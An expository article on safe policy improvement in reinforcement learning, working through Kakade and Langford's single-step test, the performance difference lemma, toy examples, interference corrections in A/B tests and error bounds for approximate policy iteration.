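# Safe policy improvement by mixing a new policy with a baseline, and why a good score on the new policy does not certify it

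## How is a new policy tested against a baseline?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions, where each decision brings a reward and changes the situation in which the next one is made. A *policy* sets the probability of each available action in every situation. Most people who want a better policy already have a working one, called the *baseline*. Safe policy improvement is the study of how to change the baseline without making its results worse.

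Much of the theory starts from a test in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002), which tries out a new policy, the *candidate*, one action at a time. Each run follows the baseline, changes a single action at a random moment, and then returns to the baseline until the run ends. Kakade and Langford proved that a good average result justifies following the candidate some of the time, but it does not by itself justify letting the candidate make every decision.

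### A walking app as a decision process

HeartSteps is a phone app that encourages people to walk. *Effect-Invariant Mechanisms for Policy Generalization* describes its first trial, in which 37 adults used the app for 42 days. Up to five times a day, the app randomly sent or withheld a suggestion to take a walk. It sent none if the sensors showed that the person was already walking.

A simplified version of such an app, with invented numbers, illustrates all the definitions. At each decision, the user's *state* is "tired" of prompts if the app sent one at the previous decision, and "fresh" otherwise. The app has two *actions*, to prompt or not to prompt. The *reward* is how much the user walks in the next half hour, on a scale from 0 to a maximum R, which is 1 here.

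| User's state | Reward after a prompt | Reward after no prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| Tired | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Every user starts fresh. The baseline, written π, prompts one time in three whatever the state.

This is a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting distribution, a reward for each action in each state, and a probability for each next state. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In *Distal Causal Excursion Effects*, a statistical paper on trials of this kind, Qian (2025) calls this assumption likely infeasible in behaviour change. A designer can weaken it by including more history in the state, but this greatly increases the number of states.

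### Value, advantage and the state distribution

A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count by giving a reward t decisions ahead the weight γ^t. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten decisions ahead counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. A rough measure of how far ahead the policy's results matter is 1/(1 − γ), which here is 10 decisions, or two days of prompts.

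The *value* of a state under π is the expected discounted reward from there on, multiplied by (1 − γ):

V_π(s) = (1 − γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], starting in s and following π.

The weights (1 − γ)γ^t add up to 1, so the value is a weighted average of rewards and lies between 0 and R. In the toy app, the value is 0.425 for a fresh user and 0.40 for a tired one.

The *action value* is the value of taking a particular action now and leaving all later decisions to the baseline:

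Q_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · E[V_π(next state)].

Prompting a fresh user has action value 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.40 = 0.45, and not prompting has action value 0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.425 = 0.4125. The *advantage* of an action is its value minus the baseline's average value in that state, A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), and it lies between −R and R. For a fresh user, the advantage is +0.025 for a prompt and −0.0125 for no prompt. For a tired user, it is −0.025 for a prompt and +0.0125 for no prompt. The advantage averages to zero over the baseline's choices in every state.

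The *state distribution* is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state:

d_π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(state at time t is s).

Under the baseline, users are fresh for 0.7 of that time and tired for 0.3. A policy's overall value, η(π), is the average of V_π over the starting distribution. It also equals the average reward over the state distribution, which for the baseline is 0.7 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.425.

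Including the factor (1 − γ) is a convention that not all sources follow. Kakade and Langford include it, as do Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade in the textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*. The lecture slides *Conservative Policy Iteration* leave it out, so values there run up to R/(1 − γ). Formulas that look different from Kakade and Langford's often differ only by this factor.

### What "safe" means here

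An improvement is safe, in this sense, when the new policy's expected value from a stated starting distribution D is no lower than the baseline's: η_D(new) ≥ η_D(π). Because this condition compares averages, a new policy can meet it and still do worse than the baseline on many single runs, or on every run from a particular starting state.

A test should state its starting distribution, which may not be the natural one, D. Kakade and Langford let the experimenter start runs from another distribution, μ, which reaches states that the baseline seldom visits. Their guarantee then covers the average over μ. They conclude that, in general, not every update can improve the results from both D and μ.

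Most work called "safe reinforcement learning" aims instead to keep a system out of harmful states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes that field as reward maximisation with hard constraints, cost budgets and safety requirements. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) defines a safe set, the states that satisfy every constraint, and a feasible set for each policy, the states from which that policy continues to satisfy them. A state can be in the safe set but outside a policy's feasible set if following that policy from there would later violate a constraint.

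A policy can meet one of these aims without meeting the other. If a candidate sends prompts to people who are driving but raises average walking, it still counts as a safe improvement in value. The reward could include a penalty for such prompts, but enough extra walking elsewhere could outweigh the penalty. A policy that never prompts anyone distracts no drivers, but in the toy app its value is 0.30, below the baseline's 0.425.

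*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) separates guarantees about the final policy from guarantees during learning, and notes that the second kind usually needs extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy. Kakade and Langford's guarantee covers the policy an update produces, but not the random actions taken during the test.

### The single-step score

Write π' for the candidate. Its *single-step score*, 𝔸, is its average advantage over the states that the baseline visits:

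𝔸 = average over s from d_π of Σ_a π'(a|s) · A_π(s, a).

Kakade and Langford call this quantity the policy advantage. Kakade (2003), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, his doctoral thesis, renames it the future advantage. Since V_π is the baseline's own average of Q_π, the score has a second form, and the test relies on it:

𝔸 = average over s from d_π of Σ_a [π'(a|s) − π(a|s)] · Q_π(s, a).

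The candidate "always prompt" gains 0.025 with fresh users and loses 0.025 with tired ones, so its score is 0.7 × 0.025 − 0.3 × 0.025 = 0.01. The score is positive even though the candidate makes the wrong choice every time a user is tired. The weights 0.7 and 0.3 are the frequencies of fresh and tired users under the baseline, and a full switch to the candidate would change them.

So a score depends on both the candidate policy and the baseline. Qian gives an example from health apps, in which two prompts in a row partly cancel each other because the user gets fed up. The measured effect of one prompt therefore shrinks as the trial's prompting rate rises, and two trials of the same prompt at different rates correctly measure different effects.

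### Running the test

Nobody knows Q_π in a real application, so Kakade and Langford estimate the score from runs. One run goes as follows.

1. Draw a starting state.
2. Before each decision, stop with probability 1 − γ. If the run does not stop, take the baseline's action and move on to the next decision.
3. On stopping, note the state s and draw one action a uniformly at random from the n_a available actions.
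4. Take that action, and let the baseline make every later decision. Add up the discounted rewards from the changed action onwards and multiply by (1 − γ). Call the result Q̂.
5. Compute x = n_a · Q̂ · [π'(a|s) − π(a|s)].

The average of x over many runs is the estimate of 𝔸.

The stopping rule in step 2 makes the states noted in step 3 follow d_π, because a run stops at decision t with probability (1 − γ)γ^t, which is the weight d_π gives to time t. Each action is chosen with probability 1/n_a, and the factor n_a in the step 5 reweighting cancels this. The expected value of x in state s is therefore Σ_a [π'(a|s) − π(a|s)] · Q_π(s, a), which is the candidate's expected advantage in that state.

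With a fresh user and the candidate "always prompt", the random action is a prompt half the time. When it is a prompt, the average x is 2 × 0.45 × (1 − 1/3) = 0.60. When it is no prompt, the average x is 2 × 0.4125 × (0 − 2/3) = −0.55. The mean of the two is 0.025, which is the correct advantage. The procedure needs so many runs because it finds this small number by averaging large positive and negative ones.

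Step 4 contains an infinite sum, but a real run has to end, so Kakade and Langford cut each run off late enough to keep the resulting error small. Dropping everything after T decisions changes the estimate by at most γ^T · R. With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, a cutoff after 66 decisions keeps this error below 0.001.

*Variance-Reduced Conservative Policy Iteration* (Agarwal, Bullins and Singh, 2022) avoids truncation error by using a second random stop. After the changed action, the run again ends with probability 1 − γ at each decision, and the experimenter records the single reward at that point instead of the whole sum. This gives the same answer on average, and the paper bounds the expected length of a run by 3/(1 − γ). The first check has to happen at the changed action itself. The printed pseudo-code makes it one decision later, which would leave out that action's immediate reward.

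A similar test already exists outside computer science. In a *micro-randomised trial* such as HeartSteps, the app randomises treatment at hundreds of decision points per person. Qian's "excursion effect" compares prompting a person with not prompting them at one decision point, with the trial's usual random policy followed before and after it. The trial policy serves as the baseline. Because that policy is random, every decision at which the app may randomise can be treated as a deviation, so one participant provides many of them.

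Qian applied the method to HeartSteps and found that prompts early in the study had a larger effect on long-term habits than later ones, even though the early prompts were further from the final measurement. A single average over all moments, such as the single-step score, would have hidden this difference. The single-step score also uses discounting, which gives early decisions more weight than late ones.

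### One set of runs, many candidates

The candidate appears only in step 5. Everything before that, the random stop, the random action and the baseline's finish, takes place without any reference to it. An experimenter who stores the state, the action, the return and the baseline's probability for that action can therefore compute x for any candidate afterwards, including one that nobody had thought of when the runs took place. In the toy app, the same runs would estimate all of these scores:

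| Candidate | Expected advantage, fresh | Expected advantage, tired | Score 𝔸 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | +0.025 | −0.025 | +0.010 |
| Prompt only fresh users | +0.025 | +0.0125 | +0.021 |
| Never prompt | −0.0125 | +0.0125 | −0.005 |

The experimenter draws the action uniformly so that the runs can be used to evaluate different candidates. If the experimenter drew it from one candidate's probabilities, the runs would suit that candidate but be of little use for evaluating others, and they would include no action that the candidate never takes.

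Kakade's thesis uses the property to score every policy in a class from one random sample, and the algorithm picks the policy with the highest score. The *Conservative Policy Iteration* slides use the same kind of data (states from the baseline, uniformly random actions) to fit a function that predicts the advantage of every action, then build a candidate policy from the actions with the highest predictions. Choosing a policy by its estimated score has its own risks, which come from using the test repeatedly.

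### How many runs?

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that an average of independent, bounded quantities lies far from its expected value. Using it requires no knowledge of the application beyond the largest reward. *Rollout Sampling Approximate Policy Iteration* (2008) states that, for k such quantities that each lie between b₁ and b₂, the chance that the average is off by Δ or more in one direction is at most exp(−2kΔ²/(b₂ − b₁)²).

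Here Q̂ lies between 0 and R and the difference in probabilities between −1 and 1. So x lies between −n_aR and n_aR, an interval of width 2n_aR. Putting that in, and doubling to allow for errors in both directions, gives Kakade and Langford's bound:

Pr(error larger than Δ) ≤ 2 · exp(−kΔ² / (2n_a²R²)).

To keep this chance below δ, the number of runs has to satisfy

k ≥ (2n_a²R²/Δ²) · ln(2/δ).

With two actions, R = 1, an accuracy of 0.005 and a failure rate of 5%, the first factor is 320,000 and the logarithm is 3.69, so the test needs about 1.18 million runs. Any truncation error is added to the 0.005.

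The scaling makes scores small, so an accuracy of 0.005 is coarser than it sounds. Suppose a candidate earns 0.05 more than the baseline at every decision and has no effect on later states. Its score is (1 − γ) × 0.05, which is 0.005 when γ = 0.9, so the 1.18 million runs are just about enough to detect a gain of 5% of the reward range. When γ = 0.99, the same gain has a score of 0.0005, and the bound requires 118 million runs.

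In the toy app, with random stops at both ends, a run takes 19 decisions on average, so 1.18 million runs take about 22 million decisions, compared with at most 7,770 in the first HeartSteps trial.

Halving Δ quadruples the number of runs needed, but lowering the failure rate δ from 5% to 1% increases it by less than half. Testing N candidates instead of one only changes ln(2/δ) to ln(2N/δ), so a thousand candidates need about 3.4 million runs, less than three times as many as one. This count holds only if N includes every policy the experimenter might have chosen, whether or not anyone looked at its score.

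The number of runs needed grows with the square of the number of actions, n_a, so ten actions take 25 times as many runs as two. Part of this growth is an artefact of Hoeffding's inequality, which uses only the range of x, while the variance of x grows roughly in proportion to n_a. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same sampler for runs of fixed length, where it picks a random moment, takes a uniformly random action and then follows the baseline to the end. The sample size in that analysis grows only linearly with the number of actions.

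The figure of 1.18 million is a worst case in other ways too. Subtracting R/2 from every return leaves the expected value of x unchanged, because the differences π'(a|s) − π(a|s) add up to zero in each state. It also halves the range of x, which cuts the requirement to about 295,000 runs. For "always prompt" in the toy app, a normal approximation based on the actual spread of x gives roughly 50,000 runs even without the subtraction, but it doesn't provide a guarantee.

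A candidate can also be tested directly, by using it and the baseline for whole runs and comparing the totals. For a single candidate, this takes far fewer runs than the single-step test. By the same inequality, about 3,500 runs of each policy are enough to estimate the difference in value to within 0.05, and the result applies directly to a full switch. But the direct comparison puts an unproven policy in charge of entire runs, which a cautious operator may have good reason to refuse. For a thousand candidates, it takes about 8.5 million runs, against 3.4 million for the single-step test. It cannot be used for an infinite class of policies, because every candidate needs runs of its own.

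### What the test requires

For the single-step test, the experimenter must be able to start new runs from a fixed distribution of starting states. This requirement falls in the middle of the scale of access to an environment in Kakade's thesis. The scale ranges from the hardest case, a single unbroken chain of experience with no restarts, to the easiest, a simulator that can produce the outcome of any action in any state. Agarwal and colleagues distinguish the case where the experimenter can choose the starting distribution from the *episodic* case, where every run begins as it naturally would.

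A walking app is episodic at best, because each new user starts a run but nobody can return a user to their state of a month ago. Resetting is much easier with text. In the language-model setting of Samanta and colleagues, the state is the prompt plus the reasoning steps so far, so a program can restart from any earlier step.

Hoeffding's inequality also assumes that the runs are independent. Qian makes a related assumption, that one participant's treatment does not affect another's outcome, and points out that it fails in trials with a social component. For example, it would fail if friends in a trial compared step counts.

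The test also requires permission to act at random. The baseline makes all but one decision in each run, which keeps the exposure small, but an advantage can be as low as −R, so a single bad action can in principle lose everything the rest of the run would have earned. Health researchers seek this permission explicitly. According to *Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health*, the protocol for the second HeartSteps study, an institutional review board at the University of Southern California approved the study and its consent procedures before anyone enrolled.

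Qian describes a further safeguard: not randomising when a prompt would be unsafe or unethical, for instance while the participant is driving. The app then sends nothing. As a result, the test can score only candidates that also send nothing at those moments, since the data contain no evidence about what a prompt would have done. If an operator forbids planned deviations altogether and has only the logs of past decisions, the estimate needs different methods and stronger assumptions.

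## Why can a policy that scores well do worse than the baseline?

In the toy walking app, the candidate "always prompt" has a single-step score of +0.01. If the app switched fully to it, the first prompt would reach a fresh user and earn 0.90, but every later prompt would reach a tired user and earn 0.15. The policy's value would be 0.1 × 0.90 + 0.9 × 0.15 = 0.225, about half the baseline's 0.425.

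This happens because a full switch changes every decision, and the early changes alter the states in which the later ones take effect. Sampling error is not a cause, because 0.01 is the exact score.

### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford proved an exact formula for the gain from a full switch, the *performance difference lemma*:

η(π') − η(π) = 1/(1 − γ) · average over s from d_π' of Σ_a π'(a|s) · A_π(s, a).

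Apart from the factor 1/(1 − γ), the right-hand side differs from the single-step score only in the states it averages over. It uses d_π', the states that the candidate visits, while the score uses d_π, the states that the baseline visits. Both use the baseline's advantages. The lemma holds for any two policies and any starting distribution.

To prove it, we switch the decisions from the baseline to the candidate one at a time. Let J_t be the value when the candidate makes the first t decisions and the baseline makes the rest. Then J₀ is the baseline's value, and J_t approaches the candidate's value as t grows, because everything after decision t has a total weight of γ^t.

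Going from J_t to J_{t+1} changes just one decision. The candidate has made all the earlier ones, so the state s_t is one that the candidate reaches. The baseline makes all the later ones, so the change is worth the baseline's advantage for the candidate's action, discounted to the start:

J_{t+1} − J_t = γ^t · E[A_π(s_t, a_t)], with the states and actions drawn from the candidate.

When we add these equations for all t, the intermediate terms cancel and the left side becomes η(π') − η(π). The right side becomes Σ γ^t · E[A_π(s_t, a_t)], which equals 1/(1 − γ) times the average of A_π over d_π', by the definition of the state distribution.

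For the toy app, the lemma gives these results:

| Candidate | Score 𝔸 | Gain predicted from the score, 𝔸/(1 − γ) | True gain from a full switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always prompt | +0.010 | +0.100 | −0.200 |
| Prompt only fresh users | +0.021 | +0.213 | +0.191 |
| Never prompt | −0.005 | −0.050 | −0.125 |

The prediction for "always prompt" fails because the share of tired users rises from 0.3 under the baseline to 0.9 under the candidate, and the candidate does badly with tired users.

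A new policy's improvement depends on the states it will visit, which nobody knows before the update. Sandhu and Parr (2026) call this a "chicken-and-egg" problem in *Approximate Next Policy Sampling*.

### A positive score followed by a loss

A smaller example, A, separates the two averages completely. It has two states, H and F, and two actions, a and b. Every run starts in H, and γ = 0.9.

| State | Action a | Action b |
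|---|---|---|
| H | pays 0.5, stays in H | pays 0.6, leads to F |
| F | pays 0.5, leads to H | pays 0, leads to H |

The baseline always plays a and the candidate always plays b. The baseline earns 0.5 at every decision, so its value is 0.5 from either state. Playing b once in H has an action value of 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.51, an advantage of +0.01. Playing b once in F has an action value of 0.45, an advantage of −0.05. The baseline never leaves H, so the candidate's score is exactly +0.01.

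After a full switch, the rewards alternate between 0.6 and 0, so the value falls from 0.5 to 0.6/(1 + 0.9) = 0.316, a loss of 0.184. The lemma gives the same loss. The candidate's discounted share of time is 0.526 in H and 0.474 in F, so its average advantage is 0.526 × 0.01 − 0.474 × 0.05 = −0.0184, and multiplying by 10 gives −0.184.

The test credits b with a good outcome because the baseline takes over in F and earns 0.5 there. The candidate would earn nothing in F. More runs would only estimate the misleading +0.01 more precisely. (Following the candidate only occasionally does beat the baseline here, since two b's then seldom come in a row.)

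The score also stays positive when the test's runs start from other states. Suppose every run starts in F. The baseline leaves F after one decision, so F makes up only 0.1 of its state distribution, and the score is 0.1 × (−0.05) + 0.9 × 0.01 = +0.004. With that start, switching fully to the new policy would lower the value from 0.5 to 0.284. An experimenter could find the problem in these runs by averaging the results for each state separately, because the average for F is −0.05.

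### A negative score followed by a gain

The error can also go in the opposite direction. In example B, action a in H again gives a reward of 0.5 and stays in H. Action b in H gives only 0.2 and leads to a state G, where a gives 0.5 and b gives 1. Both actions in G lead back to H. As before, the baseline always plays a and the candidate always plays b.

Playing b once in H reduces the immediate reward by 0.3, and the baseline then plays a in G and misses the reward of 1 that b would earn there. The score is therefore 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.03. But switching to b in both states earns 0.2 and 1 alternately, which raises the value from 0.5 to (0.2 + 0.9 × 1)/1.9 = 0.579.

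Mixtures show where the loss turns into a gain. With mixing weight α, the policy moves from H to G with probability α, so the discounted share of time in G is 0.9α times the share in H. Putting these shares into the lemma gives a gain over the baseline of

α(0.45α − 0.3)/(1 + 0.9α).

The mixture's value is below the baseline's 0.5 for every α between 0 and 2/3, with a minimum of about 0.461 near α = 0.29. It equals 0.5 at α = 2/3 and exceeds it for larger α. An operator who phased the candidate in slowly and stopped at the first sign of harm would reject a policy that is better than the baseline. For the same reason, a method that accepts only positive scores can get stuck when a useful plan requires changing several steps.

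### When is a full switch safe?

A full switch is safe if the candidate's expected advantage is non-negative in every state. This follows from the lemma because an average of non-negative numbers is non-negative whatever the weights, so the difference between d_π and d_π' does not matter.

The *policy improvement theorem* justifies policy iteration, a method that Sandhu and Parr credit to Howard (1960). The study notes *Policy Improvement Theorem (Sutton & Barto)* (2021) give the textbook version for policies that always choose the same action in a given state. If the candidate's action has an action value at least as high as the baseline's value in every state, then the candidate's value is also at least as high as the baseline's in every state. In any state where the action value is strictly higher, the candidate's value is strictly higher too.

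The conclusion holds for each starting state, so it also holds for every starting distribution, which is more than a safe improvement requires. In the toy app, "prompt only fresh users" has a positive advantage with both fresh and tired users, and switching to it fully raises the value from 0.425 to 0.616.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Example B violates it in H, but switching fully to the candidate still improves on the baseline. The condition need not hold in states that the candidate never reaches, because they have no weight in d_π'.

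This condition is hard to check because a score is one average, while the theorem requires a separate estimate for each state that the candidate might reach. The worst-case bound required 1.18 million runs for a single average, so an equally accurate estimate for a state where the baseline spends a thousandth of its time would require over a billion. If the baseline never visits the state, as with F in example A, no number of runs from the usual start is enough. Estimates also have a margin of error, so data can show that an advantage is very probably above −0.005, say, but cannot show that it is at least zero when the true figure is exactly zero.

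### The same problem in live experiments

Online companies test changes with A/B tests, in which each arriving user gets the old or the new version at random. *Markovian Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li and colleagues, 2022) cites an example from eBay. If a new search ranking steers the buyers who see it towards certain items and they buy them up, fewer are left for the other buyers. The difference between the groups then no longer measures the effect of giving everyone the new ranking. Farias and colleagues call it *Markovian interference* when the version one user gets changes the state of the system for later users.

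The A/B test mixes a baseline policy that never treats anyone with a candidate that always treats, using α = 1/2. The experimenter wants to know the gain from switching fully to the candidate, which Farias and colleagues measure as the difference in long-run average reward between the two policies.

Most companies use the *naive estimate*, the average immediate reward of treated users minus that of untreated users. It ignores later effects altogether, which makes it even more short-sighted than the single-step score. The alternative that Farias and colleagues propose, the *difference-in-Qs* (DQ) estimate, compares action values instead:

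DQ = average over the experiment's states of Q(s, treat) − Q(s, don't treat),

where Q assumes that the experiment's 50/50 policy makes all later decisions. It is a single-step test with the 50/50 mixture as its baseline.

A simplified version of their rental model, with one holiday home and invented numbers, shows the difference. In each period, either a customer arrives or the current guest (if there is one) leaves, with equal probability. A customer who finds the home vacant books it with probability 0.50, or 0.55 with a new feature. Switching fully to the new feature raises bookings per period from 0.1667 to 0.1774, a gain of 0.0108.

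During a 50/50 test, the home is vacant in 65.6% of periods, and the feature raises the chance of a booking in those periods by 0.025. The naive estimate is 0.656 × 0.025 = 0.0164, which is 52% too high because it ignores that each booking blocks the home for a while and prevents an average of 0.344 later bookings. The DQ estimate corrects for this by valuing each extra booking at 1 − 0.344 = 0.656 of a booking. The result is 0.0108, which is within 0.03% of the true effect.

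Farias and colleagues proved that this improvement is general. Let δ be the largest total variation distance, over all states, between the next-state distributions with and without treatment. The naive estimate's bias can be of order δ, as large as the effect itself, while the DQ estimate's bias is at most of order δ². The constant in front of δ² grows with the time it takes for the influence of past states to fade, so the result is useful when a treatment changes the next-state distribution only slightly and that influence fades quickly.

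Reweighting the data to imitate each full policy gives an unbiased estimate, but Farias and colleagues showed that the variance of such estimates can grow exponentially with the number of states. In the rental model, the variance of the DQ estimate grows only in proportion to the number of homes.

### Two slopes of one curve

*Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2025) explains the DQ estimate as the slope, at α = 1/2, of the curve of the mixture's value against α. The single-step score divided by (1 − γ) is the slope of the same curve at α = 0, as Kakade and Langford noted. The gain from a full switch is the curve's height at α = 1 minus its height at α = 0. Both slopes equal this gain if the curve is a straight line, and the slope at α = 1/2 also equals it if the curve is a parabola.

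Examples A and B have strongly curved lines, and the two slopes have opposite signs:

| Example | Slope at α = 0, from the single-step score | Slope at α = 1/2, from the DQ estimate | True gain from a full switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.100 | −0.215 | −0.184 |
| B | −0.300 | +0.120 | +0.079 |

The 50/50 mixture visits F often enough to show what the candidate does there. It also lowers the value of F, because the policy followed afterward plays b in F half the time. This makes b the worse action even in H. But the bound on the DQ estimate's bias gives no useful guarantee here, because the action in H completely determines the next state and δ is 1. The middle slope has the right sign in both examples, but it could have the wrong sign on a more complicated curve.

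Measuring this slope also means letting the candidate make half of all decisions. In example A, the operator would earn 0.457 during the experiment, compared with 0.5 under the baseline. The single-step test lets the candidate make only one decision per run.

Farias and colleagues also derive a correction that needs no 50/50 experiment. *Trust-region methods*, which limit how much each new policy can differ from the last, predict the candidate's value by adding 𝔸/(1 − γ) to the baseline's. In example A this predicts 0.6. The corrected formula recomputes the action values using the rewards the candidate would collect in each state. A discounted version predicts 0.06, which is too low (the true value is 0.316) but correctly below the baseline's 0.5. The correction requires knowing the reward for b in F. A single-step test started in H cannot measure this reward, because it never changes two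 decisions in a row.

### How well does the correction work?

Most of the evidence comes from simulators, where the true effect of a full switch is known. Farias and colleagues first simulated a rental market with 5,000 homes and a true effect of 1.5%. The DQ estimate had the lowest bias of the methods they tried, and the lowest overall error at every experiment length. An alternative design, which randomises the homes as well as the customers, can do better when demand far exceeds supply.

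They then simulated ride-hailing in Manhattan, with about 300,000 requests a day, and tested three rules for choosing between idle drivers and drivers who already had passengers. The true effects were +0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%. Only the DQ estimate had the right sign in all three cases. Its relative bias was larger than in the rental market, partly because the simulator has far too many states to compute action values exactly, so the researchers approximated them from how many drivers had each number of passengers.

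In *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023), Farias, Li and colleagues extended the theory to discounted rewards and built the method into the testing platform of Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. Their example is high-definition livestreaming, which makes people watch each video for longer but can use up their attention, battery or data sooner. The published results come from a simulation fitted to Douyin's user data, with 100 million viewers per experiment. Effects are percentages of total watch time, with standard deviations in brackets.

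| True effect | Naive estimate | DQ estimate | DQ estimate with predictions subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | +0.30 (0.17) | −0.05 (2.01) | −0.05 (0.03) |
| −0.17 | +0.99 (0.25) | −0.15 (2.95) | −0.15 (0.03) |
| −0.50 | +2.95 (0.17) | −0.49 (2.03) | −0.49 (0.03) |
| −1.89 | +9.43 (0.22) | −1.92 (2.44) | −1.92 (0.04) |

The naive estimate has the wrong sign in every row. The plain DQ estimate is nearly right on average, but it varies so much that we would learn little from one experiment, even with 100 million viewers. The estimate in the last column first subtracts a rough prediction of each viewer's remaining watch time, which removes most of the noise.

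The plain version is also sensitive to small imbalances in how many videos are treated. When the simulated platform treated 50.1% of videos instead of the intended 50%, the plain version gave estimated gains of between 2.70% and 4.98% for these four harmful changes. It adds or subtracts a viewer's entire remaining watch time at each video, so even a tiny imbalance leaves a large amount that doesn't cancel. The imbalance hardly changed the estimates from the version that subtracts predictions.

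Jia, Johari and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentation for Different Scheduling Policies on Queues*, simulated rules for assigning tasks to servers and found that the DQ estimate's standard deviation was generally 50 to 500 times the naive estimate's. They reduce this noise by estimating the same effect from both response times and queue lengths. Little's law relates the averages of these two quantities, and a weighted combination of the two estimates cancels part of the noise they share.

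The standard DQ estimate was also substantially biased in Johari, Peng and Xing's simulations of systems that change over time, including one based on arrivals at a hospital emergency department. Their version of the estimate adds up rewards only over the next k steps after each decision. The choice of k matters because a short window misses some delayed effects and a long one collects too much noise. In a two-state test that ran for 5,000 steps, the average error was 49% of the true effect with immediate rewards only, 23% with k = 3, and over 11,000% with all later rewards included.

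A company that only has to decide whether to launch may not need the correction. In *When Does Interference Matter?*, Johari, Li and colleagues (2024) studied a booking platform where a treatment moves the chance of a booking in the same direction however many listings are free. They proved that the ordinary test then has its stated false-positive rate, and found that in large markets it detects real effects more often than tests based on unbiased estimates. When a treatment raises the chance of a booking at some levels of availability and lowers it at others, the ordinary test can be arbitrarily worse.

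That result relies on the booking model, in which a treatment that raises the chance of a booking in every state also raises total bookings. In the Douyin simulation, the new feature increased the watch time of every video but reduced total watch time because viewers left sooner. An immediate benefit in every state therefore does not make a full switch safe. The policy improvement theorem requires a non-negative advantage in every state, and the advantage includes later effects.

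## What goes wrong when policy iteration trusts its scores?

*Greedy policy iteration* evaluates the current policy, replaces it with one that takes the action with the highest action value in every state, and repeats. If the action values are exact, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that each new policy is at least as good as the last. If there are also finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many policies that always take the same action in a given state, so the process must stop, and it stops only at an optimal policy.

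In the toy walking app, policy iteration needs only two switches to reach a policy that no further change improves, even from a poor start. It starts with "always prompt", which has a value of 0.225. Under that policy, not prompting has a higher action value than prompting for both kinds of user (for fresh users, 0.2325 against 0.225), so the first switch is to "never prompt", which has a value of 0.30. Under "never prompt", prompting a fresh user has an action value of 0.36, so the second switch is to "prompt only fresh users", which has a value of 0.616.

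Most applications have too many states to compute exact values, so a program estimates them from runs, often using a formula with far fewer parameters than there are states. The greedy switch then takes the action with the highest estimate, which may be high because the action is good or because the estimate is wrong.

### How much can one switch lose?

Suppose that the estimate of V_π is off by at most e in every state, and that the program knows the rewards and the probabilities of the next states. It calculates an action's estimated value as

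(1 − γ) · r(s, a) + γ · E[estimated value of the next state],

which is off by at most γe. At worst, the estimate for the greedy action is γe too high and the estimate for the baseline's choice is γe too low. The greedy action's true advantage is therefore at least −2γe in every state. By the performance difference lemma, the gain from a full switch is an average of these advantages divided by 1 − γ, so

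V_π'(s) ≥ V_π(s) − 2γe/(1 − γ) for every starting state s.

Kakade and Langford use this bound to describe greedy methods as guaranteeing a limit on the loss but no improvement. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.98. When R = 1, no policy can lose more than 1, so this limit is uninformative.

Example C shows how an error of 0.01 in the value estimates can lower a policy's value from 0.99 to 0. Every run starts in state X. The action "move" gives a reward of 0.99 and leads to state Y, where every later decision also gives 0.99. The action "stay" gives no reward and remains in X. The baseline moves, so its value is 0.99 in both states. Suppose the program estimates 1.00 for X and 0.98 for Y. Staying then appears to be worth 0.99 × 1.00 = 0.99, and moving 0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.98. The greedy policy therefore stays in X forever and receives no reward. Staying once and then moving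 would lower the value by only about 0.01, but the new policy makes the same mistake at every decision.

### What happens after many rounds?

Another round would repair example C, because evaluating the new policy would show that X is now worth almost nothing. But each round can also introduce new errors elsewhere. Scherrer and Lesner (2012), in *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes*, give the standard long-run bound. After many rounds, the policy's value falls short of the optimal value, in the worst state, by at most

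2γe/(1 − γ)².

The horizon factor 1/(1 − γ) appears twice because each round may shrink the previous shortfall only by a factor of γ, while adding a new loss of up to 2γe/(1 − γ). Over many rounds, these losses accumulate to 1/(1 − γ) times the loss from one round. With e = 0.01, the bound is 1.8 for γ = 0.9 and 198 for γ = 0.99. To guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.1 with γ = 0.99, the value estimates would have to be accurate to about 0.000005.

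The bound is tight, meaning that no smaller one holds for every problem. Scherrer and Lesner reproduce an example from a 1996 textbook by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, with states numbered from 1 up. In every state after the first, a policy can move down one state without penalty or stay and incur a penalty, which is larger in higher states. The best policy always moves. In each round, small errors make staying look as good as moving, but only in one state, and the new policy may stay there. The next round corrects that mistake but allows the same one in the state above, where the penalty is larger. As the rounds continue, the loss in the affected state approaches the bound. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (2013) extends this result to methods that only partly evaluate each policy before switching.

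Bertsekas (2011) notes in a survey that the bound is tight in theory, but that losses are usually smaller in practice. He explains that adding the same constant to every state's estimate can make e as large as we like, but it raises all the action values equally and so leaves the greedy policy unchanged. Errors can lead to a worse policy only if they differ between states.

The bound also improves if the policies stop changing. Bertsekas shows that the final policy is then within 2γe/(1 − γ) of optimal, without the second horizon factor. Scherrer and Lesner reduce the bound another way, by cycling through the last m policies, using each for one decision, and evaluating the whole cycle in every round. With γ = 0.99 and m = 100, this makes the long-run bound about 63 times smaller.

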